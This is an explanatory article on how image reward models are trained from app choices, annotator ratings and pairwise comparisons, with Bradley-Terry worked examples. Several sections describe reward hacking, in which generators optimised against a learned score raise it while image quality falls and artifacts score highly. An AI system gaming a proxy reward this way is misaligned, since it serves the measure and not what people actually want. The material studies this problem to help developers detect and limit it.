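# Training reward models for image generators from user feedback, manual labels and pairwise comparisons, and the risk of over-optimising the score

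## What an image reward model does and why its score is only a stand-in

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and estimates, as a single number, how good people would judge the image to be for that prompt. Developers train it on human feedback and then use it to improve an image generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues released the first general-purpose image reward model in *ImageReward* (2023). *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as a core component of modern text-to-image systems.

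Reward models are useful because they are fast. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, scored 1,152 images at each of 150 training steps, or about 173,000 images in a single run, and no panel of people could have kept up. But the score is still an estimate, and training can keep raising it after the images have stopped getting better.

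### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a flow model, the developer takes an image x from the training set and an array of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the image, x − ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many images, noise draws and values of t. Many different images could have produced the same mixture, so the best available prediction is an average over all of them, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains. To make a new picture, the generator starts from fresh noise and takes K small steps along the predicted direction v, a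 rule that *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) writes as

x_(t + 1/K) = x_t + (1/K)·v

FLUX.2-dev, the 32-billion-parameter generator that Ban and colleagues trained, takes 50 such steps by default.

This loss measures distance from the training images, not what people like. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the denoising objective used in supervised training of diffusion models does not directly capture what people prefer in composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt, and *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) makes a similar point about text-to-image models. The training images are also noisy and differ from what users ask for. The ImageReward paper attributes familiar faults to this mismatch, including wrong numbers of objects and distorted or duplicated limbs. A sixth finger changes a small share of the pixels, so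 it presumably adds little to a squared error, though a person notices it at once.

### The score and the feedback behind it

As a function, the reward model is r(x, c), with x the image and c the prompt. Developers use it in three ways.

Developers can use the scores to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring images from a pool and training the generator further on those. The ImageReward paper describes this approach as indirect and expects only mild gains from it. Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and choose among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the generator makes n images for one prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. The ImageReward paper demonstrates this with n = 64, which leaves 63 of the 64 images unused.

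The third use is to train the generator on the score directly. Su and colleagues write the usual objective as

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β·KL(generator ‖ reference)

The first term is the average score over prompts and generated images. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generator produces images with the same probabilities as the reference model it started from and grows as those probabilities move apart. β sets how strong the penalty is. Several algorithms optimise this objective or a close variant, including GRPO, which scores a group of images for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

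The human feedback comes in three kinds. User feedback comes from people using an image app. It can be explicit, as when someone presses thumbs-down on a portrait with a warped hand, or implicit, as when they save a different picture to their phone. A rating is a score that a paid annotator gives a single image, such as 4 out of 5 for the visual quality of a lighthouse picture. A pairwise comparison is a person's choice between two images shown side by side, such as two pictures of a cat in red moccasins. The kinds overlap in practice. Ban and colleagues work at Arena, whose public leaderboard is based on users' blind votes between two generators' images, so each vote is both user feedback and a pairwise comparison. Many reward models learn from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the chance that one image beats another depends only on the difference between their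 scores.

### The proxy problem

The developer wants to raise the judgement that people would make of each image, written r*(x, c). People have looked at only a few images, so r* is unknown for the rest, and training uses the reward model's score as a proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward, r*, minus the proxy. The gap should be small on average for images much like the ones people judged, but the feedback gives little guidance about its size on other images.

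A scorer learns from a finite set of judgements on images from particular generators, but the purpose of training a generator against it is to change the images that generator produces. The survey describes how this pushes the generator towards kinds of images that the scorer's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that correlate with quality.

There is some direct evidence that image scorers separate images less well when the images come from generators newer than their training data. HPSv3, a widely used scorer, learned largely from images by older generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) measured the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores across different images of the same prompt. It was 3.53 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator covered by the training data, and 2.79 for images from the newer Qwen-Image, which was not covered. After further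 training on comparisons of Qwen-Image pictures, the second figure doubled to 5.63, while the first hardly changed. The spread of HPSv3's scores also fell during reinforcement learning, from 1.07 to 0.82. Part of that fall may be correct, because the images had grown more alike, and a wide spread doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. But a scorer that barely separates the images in a group provides little to guide the training except its own errors. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) reports a cruder version of the problem, in which scorers trained on the older ImageReward data gave the top mark to most high-quality images.

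Over-optimisation means raising the score until it stops tracking human judgement, so that image quality stalls or falls as the score rises. Many papers call this reward hacking, though some define the term more strictly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses it only for cases where scores increase and people judge the images to be worse. The damage is often visible. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that images with unrealistic artifacts received high scores under every type of reward it examined.

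### The 2022 experiment with language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied text rather than images, but later work still borrows their design and vocabulary. Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation would have taken a very large number of human labels, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, and treated its scores as the true quality.

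A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth of them for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

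They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone: it is log n − (n − 1)/n. As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, roughly in a straight line. The gold score rose with it at first, then flattened and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold curves, with R as the gain in gold score over the original model:

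best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α gives the early rate of gain, and β gives the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. At that point, twice the ideal distance, the optimised model is no better than the original by the gold standard, even though its proxy score is the highest it has been. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula's prediction held.

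Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) gained less from the optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as ending the training sooner and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further in KL than best-of-n did for a comparable effect, so d cannot be used to compare methods.

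Gao and colleagues explain the curves through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, with both terms normally distributed. Choosing outputs with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. The expected true gain is the proxy gain times Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)), so with equal variances half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of error inflates the apparent gain, but further optimisation never lowers the expected true score. It therefore can't explain the fall in the gold curve, which they mainly suspect comes from outputs shifting away from the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The same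 could happen with background detail in images.

The gold scorer is a clever part of the design, but also its weak point. The experiment shows how the scores of two networks diverge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the further gap between a person's recorded label and what that person really wanted.

Later work has extended the result, though still only for text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to language models trained directly on preferences, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recording the highest gold score achievable with each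 proxy. That score grew only as the square root of log M, although plain log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed from the original model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data do not support moving further from that model. Taken alone, the formula implies that increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

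### The same shape in images

Ban and colleagues report a similar result for images. They trained their scorer on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, a dataset about as broad as any described. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on that score alone, the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened when they used PickScore, an older public scorer. Even the best saved version from the first run won only 50.7% of comparisons against the original generator, and the best from the PickScore run won 46.1%. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, the figures were 26.6% and 33.4%, despite an added reward for legible text.

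A vision-language model judged these win rates, and each run used a single random seed, so I would not rely on the exact values. No one fitted α and β for these runs, and the 2022 coefficients don't predict how soon an image generator will peak. But the curve has the same shape, even with five million votes.

When Ban and colleagues combined the same scorer with separate checks on image content and known exploits, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, which is based on people's votes. So a learned score can lead to images that people prefer, up to some point and under some conditions, but where that point lies cannot be judged from the score alone.

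Building and using an image reward model takes several steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest. A team first collects feedback, which determines whose preferences the reward model can learn and which generators' images it learns from. The team then fits a reward model to each kind of feedback and combines the results where the kinds disagree. Before training the generator, it tests the reward model on judgements that were not used to fit it. It then uses the reward model to optimise the generator or select among its outputs, and checks the resulting images with people or with measures not used in training. Where the score and those checks disagree, the team has to limit the optimisation or repair the reward model.

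## Collecting user signals, manual labels and comparisons

The way a team collects feedback affects what a reward model can learn from it. In the supplement to *HPSv3*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) report training the same network separately on several public datasets. Trained on choices people made in a web app, the network predicted 70.6% of held-out choices from that app but only 61.0% of the ImageReward comparisons, which came from paid annotators. Trained on the ImageReward comparisons, it predicted 65.5% of those and 64.4% of the app's choices. The datasets also use different prompts and generators, so the form of the feedback explains at most part of the difference.

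### Choices in a web app

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built an app where a user types a prompt and sees two images. The user picks one or declares a tie, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing four images, and showing two without a tie option. Users were more engaged and raters agreed more when the app showed two images and allowed ties.

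The researchers recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They required a Gmail or Discord login, banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app, and capped each user's interactions, initially at 1,000. By the time of the paper, they had collected 968,965 choices from 6,394 people. A later release contains 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which still uses it. Users came to make pictures, not to earn money, so the main costs were presumably the app and the computing power to generate the images.

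Each choice records whether an image suits the person who wrote the prompt, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict users' choices in the test set, and they scored 68.0%. Random guessing scores 56.8%, because a prediction earns half a point when either the guess or the true answer, but not both, is a tie. PickScore, the reward model the team trained on users' choices, scored 70.5%. The researchers call this superhuman, but they also note that the judges saw only the prompt, which may not have fully described the picture the user had in mind.

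The app also distorts the data in its own ways. A winning image stays on the screen, so one favourite can win many comparisons in a row, and those comparisons are not fully independent. The choices are also only relative. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people inspect images from the dataset and found that only about 10% were free of artifacts and implausible content. Users must often have picked the less flawed of two flawed pictures. People, dogs and cats are the most common subjects, so the choices give much less guidance on subjects such as diagrams or product shots.

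### Remixes on Picsart

*Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) used records from Picsart, an image-editing platform, instead of asking users anything. Picsart counts a remix when a member reuses another member's published image in an edit, and the researchers treated remixes as approval.

They labelled an image popular if it ranked in the top 1% by number of remixes over ten months, or if any of 174 influential users had remixed it. They then paired popular images with unremixed images made from the same prompt. This produced 3 million pairs from 1.7 million images and 104,000 prompts, based on the behaviour of 1.5 million users. About 8% of the images counted as popular.

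The difficulty is that an image may have no remixes because hardly anyone saw it. This is exposure bias. If each view leads to a remix with probability p, the chance of no remixes after v views is

(1 − p)^v

If one view in 500 leads to a remix, an image with 100 views has an 82% chance of having no remixes, so the lack of them is very weak evidence about its appeal. After 2,000 views the chance is under 2%, so a lack of remixes suggests that the image has low appeal.

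Isajanyan and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a minimum number of views before an image without remixes could enter the dataset. They set the minimum at the 99th percentile of the views that remixed images had received before their first remix. They also tried to match the popular and unpopular images for exposure. All the images appeared under a single Picsart profile, so the size of a creator's following could not affect the result.

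These measures protect the "unpopular" label better than the "popular" one. The team picked popular images by total remixes rather than remixes per view, so an image could reach the top 1% partly because the platform kept showing it. The most active tenth of users also produced about 40% of the remixes. People may also like an image they don't remix, such as a portrait they admire but have no use for in an edit. Statistical corrections for missing feedback can account for low exposure, but they don't separate dislike from a lack of need.

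Popularity also differs from quality. The Picsart prompts include more backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion than those in other datasets. One example is a prompt for a golden round frame on a black background. Such an image is useful as raw material even if nobody would admire it by itself. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, picked the popular image in 51.9% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A widely used aesthetic scorer picked it in 55.3%. On HPDv2, a dataset of paid annotators' preferences, the two scorers' accuracy was 62.5% and 72.6% respectively.

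Remixes are still predictable enough for the team's reward model, also called Social Reward, to choose the popular image in 69.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.6% for PickScore and about 60% for ImageReward. Social Reward had an advantage in that test because it was trained on Picsart data, so the researchers also took 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated 20 images for each, and had Social Reward and PickScore each choose the best one. Popular Picsart creators then judged which choice was more likely to become popular on the platform. They favoured Social Reward's choice in 52% of cases and PickScore's in 31%.

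When the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images selected by Social Reward, the aesthetic score and three other reward models' scores rose, but the CLIP score fell from 0.280 to 0.278 on general prompts and from 0.260 to 0.256 on Picsart's own prompts. The researchers suggest that users accept a looser match to the prompt if the image is better to edit. The drop is tiny but consistent with this explanation.

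### ImageReward's annotators

Paid annotation lets a team decide which images people judge and by what criteria. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues chose prompts from the 1.8 million in DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from real users. To avoid choosing many near-copies, they turned each prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and repeatedly selected prompts whose neighbours had not yet been chosen. They selected 10,000 prompts, each with four to nine images.

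The annotator first assigned the prompt to one of 12 categories and flagged it if its meaning was unclear or if it contained sexual, violent or defamatory material or personal information. The annotator then assessed the images one at a time, giving each three ratings from 1 to 7, for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether things have the right shape and parts) and its overall quality. They also ticked boxes for specific problems, such as malformed bodies, repeated content, heavy blur and anything that caused psychological discomfort. Malformed bodies were by far the most common problem, appearing in 21% of images when averaged over the prompt categories, while repeated content appeared in about 3%.

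Finally, the annotator dragged all the images for the prompt into five slots from best to worst, with no more than two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. Where criteria conflicted, the guidelines usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of the match to the prompt, except when one image matched the prompt clearly better and was only slightly worse in other ways. A reward model trained on these rankings learns the guidelines' priorities as well as the annotators' taste.

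The work took two months and yielded valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons. A ranking of k images gives up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and the average prompt gave about 15. One person ranked all the images for a prompt, so misjudging one image makes several comparisons wrong. Xu and colleagues list the single annotator per prompt as a limitation, although inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back.

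The annotators were also a select group. Isajanyan and colleagues report that there were 24 of them. A professional company recruited them, and applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators were not hired. Almost 96% had at least a college-level education. They worked with Chinese machine translations of the prompts, and the guidelines told them to search the web when they met an unfamiliar Western artist or style. Such a group can apply a standard consistently, but its members are judging images that other people requested, sometimes working from a translation of the request.

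### Marking faults and answering checklists

A fidelity rating of 3 doesn't show where the fault is. For their RichHF-18K dataset, Liang and colleagues asked annotators to click on the faulty places in about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images. Annotators used one colour of point for distorted or implausible content and another for places where the image didn't match the prompt. Each point stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. Annotators then clicked on the words in the prompt that the image didn't match, such as "yellow" if the prompt "a yellow cat" had produced a black cat. They also rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

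Three people annotated each image. The researchers averaged their ratings and their maps of marked points, and used a majority vote to decide which words to label. Developers can use the resulting maps to find and repaint a damaged region, which they could not do with a single score.

Collecting this much detail took the 27 annotators around 3,000 hours, which is roughly 200 seconds per person per image, or ten minutes of labour per image. The annotators also marked faces and hands more often than necessary. These areas do contain more faults, but people also look at them more closely, and the team had to keep reminding annotators to be less fussy.

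Liang and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from PickScore, which was trained on users' choices. The correlation was only 0.01 for the plausibility ratings and 0.20 for the overall ratings. This test puts PickScore at a disadvantage, because it was trained to compare images made for the same prompt and the ratings covered many prompts. Still, the near-zero correlation with plausibility suggests that PickScore learned little about distorted bodies and objects from users' choices.

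Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, replaced the overall rating with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the details are relatively refined. The checklist has 64 questions for video and 61 for still images. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), 25 of the image questions concern fidelity, 14 quality, 13 composition, 8 safety and emotion, and only one the match to the prompt. The team sampled 48,000 images from ImageReward's dataset, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 and collected 3 million answers.

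Annotators chose a level on each of 18 graded scales, and the team converted these levels into answers to the 61 questions. On a scale from poor to excellent, for example, an image marked "good" gets a yes to "at least average" and "at least good" and a no to "excellent". The 3 million answers therefore come from fewer than 900,000 human choices. Questions about hands apply only when the image contains hands.

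A checklist makes it easier to see why an image scored badly. Xu, Huang and colleagues still needed people's comparisons to set the weights, such as how much a clumsy composition should matter relative to a missing finger.

### How raters use a scale

Two people can see the same quality in an image and give it different numbers. A simple model writes the rating that person j gives image i as

rating = a_j + b_j·q_i + noise

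where q_i is the image's quality, a_j is the person's general generosity and b_j is how widely they spread their marks. If different people rate different images, some of the variation in the ratings reflects who did the rating.

Even experts differ widely in how they use a rating scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements both as ratings from 1 to 5 and as pairwise comparisons. The average rating ranged from 2.30 for the strictest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, so a 3 was above average for the first and below average for the second. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

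In a comparison, the same person judges both images, so the generosity term a_j cancels and the sign of b_j·(q_1 − q_2) decides the choice. The study found that annotators agreed with the group more in comparisons, where rank correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923, than in ratings, where they ranged from 0.714 to 0.870. But personal habits affect comparisons too. Annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of cases, and those with many ties agreed less with the group. "Image A" won 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the annotator.

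The cancelled term still contains useful information. A comparison between two ruined images can give the same label as one between two excellent images, and only a rating records the difference in quality.

### A million comparisons in HPDv3

HPDv3, the dataset used to train the HPSv3 scorer, contains 1.08 million images with their prompts and 1.17 million comparisons. Ma and colleagues kept 103,700 prompts from HPDv2 and ran newer generators on them, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also captioned 57,759 photographs from the internet using vision-language models and gave the captions to generators, so that annotators could compare generated images with a real photograph. The photographs set an upper reference point that earlier datasets lacked.

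Another 331,955 images came from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its users receive four images for a prompt on the chat platform Discord and pick one. These picks are user feedback, not paid labels, though the dataset contains both.

Before any annotator saw a pair, the team used an automatic aesthetic scorer to select the best of about 5 million photographs. The public scorer was strongly biased towards oil paintings, so the researchers trained a replacement on 20,000 images of their own. Otherwise, this bias would have affected which photographs became the standard of quality.

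To qualify, annotators had to match the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that professional artists had judged. Between 9 and 19 people then compared each pair in the main collection. In the instructions, reproduced in the supplement, annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the text, choose the image they preferred, and not judge only by the match to the prompt. ImageReward's guidelines also usually ranked that match below fidelity, so both datasets probably underrate images that follow a difficult prompt exactly but look plain.

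A single comparison is quick. In two examples from the supplement, nine annotators averaged 9.56 seconds and 19 averaged 5.74 seconds, for totals of 86 and 109 seconds of labour per pair. The fastest response took 0.945 seconds, barely enough time to look at both images. Pick-a-Pic's team banned users for judging too fast, but a fast answer may be right when one image is obviously worse.

For training, Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This removes many mistakes, but also close comparisons, where people reasonably disagree. Such comparisons become more common during reinforcement learning, as the generator's images grow more alike.

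Comparing images on criteria written for each pair records why one image won, but Qian, Jia and colleagues' *DyCoRM* (2026) reports that this costs substantially more than collecting overall preferences. One annotator proposed five criteria for each pair, such as the legibility of the text on a poster, and others revised the list until three in a row had nothing to change. Annotators then compared the images on every criterion and overall, and the team kept a label only if more than 70% agreed. This produced 94,572 labelled criteria but only 23,378 pairs.

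### Agreement and the limit on accuracy

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs from 40 separate prompts. Two annotators preferred the same image in 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers did so in 71.2%. The annotators' majority choice matched a researcher's choice in 73.4% of pairs, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator, so collecting several votes per pair helps.

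Disagreement limits every scorer, including a perfect one. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first image of a pair. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best a scorer can do is to predict the more common choice, which matches a new annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If A is the average agreement over many pairs, the highest possible preference accuracy lies between

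A and ½·(1 + √(2A − 1))

The exact limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. It equals A if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and reaches the upper value if every pair is equally contentious.

ImageReward's figure of 65.3% puts the limit on accuracy between 65.3% and 77.7%. The ImageReward model reached 65.1% on its test set, which may be close to the most that such labels allow. The calculation is approximate because the test labels came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers.

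HPDv2 had less agreement, which Ma and colleagues calculated at 59.9%. Only one annotator ranked each group of four training images, while ten people judged each group in the test set, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). HPDv3 reached 76.5%. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to how they built the dataset, but part of it may come from easier pairs, since HPDv3 compares photographs and images from recent generators with images from models as old as Stable Diffusion 1.1.

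Agreement figures for other kinds of label need similar care. Liang and colleagues report that all three annotators in RichHF-18K gave the same rating about 25% of the time and stayed within one point of each other about 85% of the time. Xu, Huang and colleagues report 89.29% consistency for VisionReward's image answers. This is hard to compare with the 65.3% figure, because yes-or-no questions produce high agreement by chance when most of the answers are the same. If two people answer at random, each saying "no" 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time.

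Pick-a-Pic has no comparable figure for its users, because each of them judged images for their own prompt. Its user identifiers do let researchers study differences in taste directly. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the 631 most active users and held out 50 pairs from each to test whether a personalised reward could predict that user's choices. Some of the apparent noise in pooled labels comes from people wanting different things. More votes make the majority's taste clearer, but a reward model that gives each image one score for everyone still can't match the minority's.

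### The three sources side by side

Arena's votes belong in the first and last rows of this table.

| Source | Volume | Cost | Main biases | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Pick-a-Pic: 968,965 choices. Picsart: 3 million pairs from 1.5 million users | Very low per signal, but it requires a working product and, for implicit signals, heavy filtering | Exposure, very active users, silence mistaken for dislike, popularity mistaken for quality | Learning what a product's own users want, on prompts they really write |
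| Manual labels | RichHF-18K: about 18,000 images. VisionReward: 48,000 images and 3 million derived answers | High: about 200 seconds per person per image for RichHF-18K | Written guidelines, different uses of the scale, extra attention to faces and hands | Finding particular faults and judging whether an image is good enough by itself |
| Pairwise comparisons | ImageReward: 136,892. HPDv3: 1.17 million | About 6 to 10 seconds per judgement in HPDv3's two examples, multiplied by 9 to 19 people | No absolute level of quality, habits with ties, loss of close calls through filtering | Ranking images made for the same prompt |

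## Turning pairwise comparisons into a quality score

A comparison records only which of two images someone preferred, but choosing images or training a generator requires a score for each image. Most image reward models get that score from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In 2026, Su and colleagues still treated it as the standard formulation for image scorers.

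### From votes to a gap in scores

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of two images made for the same prompt. The model sets the chance that a person picks A at

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each image a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Turned round, the formula gives the gap in scores that matches a given share of votes, P:

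r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The curve follows from assuming that each person perceives an image's quality with some random error and picks the image that seems better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains how the formula depends on the distribution of these errors. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, give the Bradley-Terry model, while normally distributed errors give a slightly different S-curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice between them makes little practical difference. A more important assumption is that an image keeps the same score whichever image it is compared with.

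### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for scores that make the recorded votes likely. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

Let p be the probability the model gave to the actual result. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) for the winner's score and 1 − p for the loser's, so each vote pushes the winner up and the loser down with a force of 1 − p. Suppose one lighthouse picture leads another by 3 points. If the voter picks the leader, the force is only 0.05, because the model already gave that result a 95% chance. If the voter picks the other picture, the force is 0.95, about 20 times as strong. Unlikely results therefore move the scores most, which is useful when the model was wrong but also gives mistaken clicks a large influence.

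A neural network has no separate score for each image that training could adjust. It has shared weights θ, and with a learning rate η one step changes them by

η·(1 − p)·(∇r_w − ∇r_l)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A vote on one lighthouse picture thus also shifts the scores of other pictures with similar features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

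Some papers present the loss in another form. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained by minimising the KL divergence between the recorded vote and the model's predicted probabilities. Ma and colleagues show in their supplement that this is the same loss when each vote has a clear winner.

### A worked example

Three images, A, B and C, come from the same prompt. People prefer A to B in 8 of 10 votes, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap between their scores is ln 4 = 1.39. They prefer B to C in 6 of 10, so that gap is ln 1.5 = 0.41. Each image has a single score, so the gap between A and C is the sum of the two, 1.79, and the model predicts that A beats C in 86% of votes.

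Suppose that people also compare A and C directly, and A wins only 7 of 10. That result implies a gap of ln(7/3) = 0.85, less than half of 1.79, so no set of three scores can match all three results, and training produces a compromise. With ten votes on every pair, the loss is lowest at roughly A = 1.17, B = 0.15 and C = 0.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the first two pairs | Best fit to all three |
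|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| A beats C | 70% | 86% | 76% |

The best fit misses each result by about 6 percentage points. With so few votes, these misses are not evidence against the model. If A's true share against C were 86%, A would still win 7 or fewer of 10 votes about 16% of the time. The same percentages from 100 votes per pair would be hard to explain by chance.

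Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one set of scores fits the vote shares exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the loop from A to B to C and back gives 1.39 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 0.94. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the condition fails, the scores also depend on which pairs the team collected. If the comparison of A with C had received 1,000 votes and the other pairs ten each, its fitted share would have moved close to 70% and the errors on the other pairs would have grown.

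The compromise can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, with rounded figures, A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 88%. The majority in each pair supports the order A, B, C. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks images by the total votes they win, so B's large margin over C puts it above A.

Xing traces such patterns to limited attention. A near-even vote may mean that two options are about equally good, or that they differ in a way few people notice, such as a sixth finger on someone in the back row of a crowd. Under the model, both cases produce a small gap in score. In people's votes on language models' answers, Xing found loops that sampling noise could not explain, so the problem does occur there, but nobody has measured how often it reverses the order of two images.

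### How yes-or-no votes carry the size of a difference

A single vote contains no information about how much better the winner was. The size comes from how often similar votes go the same way. If a share P of people prefer A, the average loss for a gap d is

−P·log sigmoid(d) − (1 − P)·log sigmoid(−d)

This is lowest at d = ln(P / (1 − P)), the gap from the formula above. Votes against A stop the gap from growing too wide.

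Repeated votes on the same pair provide P directly. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers judge each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, then trained their scorer to match the share of votes instead of a single winner. A 3–2 split becomes a target of 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Training on a single winner would often have discarded this information, since 46.6% of the pairs split 3–2. They also gave more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed.

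Most image datasets record only one choice for each pair, so the network has to learn from many similar pairs. If sharp portraits beat slightly blurred ones in 80% of several thousand different comparisons, the loss pushes the typical gap between their scores towards 1.39, even though no two people judged the same pair. This requires enough pairs that differ mainly in sharpness. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) argues that comparisons between images with little in common often reveal little about fine differences like this.

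No finite score gap fits a unanimous vote. If A wins 10 out of 10, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as the gap d grows. If each image's score can vary independently, training would keep pushing the two scores apart. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each side, which turns 10–0 into 11–1 and gives a gap of ln 11 = 2.40. This is a form of prior, and stopping training early has a similar effect.

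A large network has the same problem on a bigger scale. Every pair with a single vote is unanimous, so a network that memorises its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two images' scores. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward quickly overfitted, and got better results by freezing some of its layers. Filtering out close comparisons, as Ma and colleagues did with their annotated pairs, makes the problem worse because few narrow wins remain to limit the gaps.

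### The constant that comparisons leave open

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Add any number k(c) to every score for prompt c, and nothing changes:

(r_A + k(c)) − (r_B + k(c)) = r_A − r_B

In the worked example, scores of 1.17, 0.15 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 101.17, 100.15 and 100, so we cannot tell from the votes whether any of the three is good enough to use. A score of zero has no special meaning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single reward score cannot be read as a probability either. A product that should show only acceptable images needs a further calibration step, or ratings, which can supply the constant that the votes leave undetermined.

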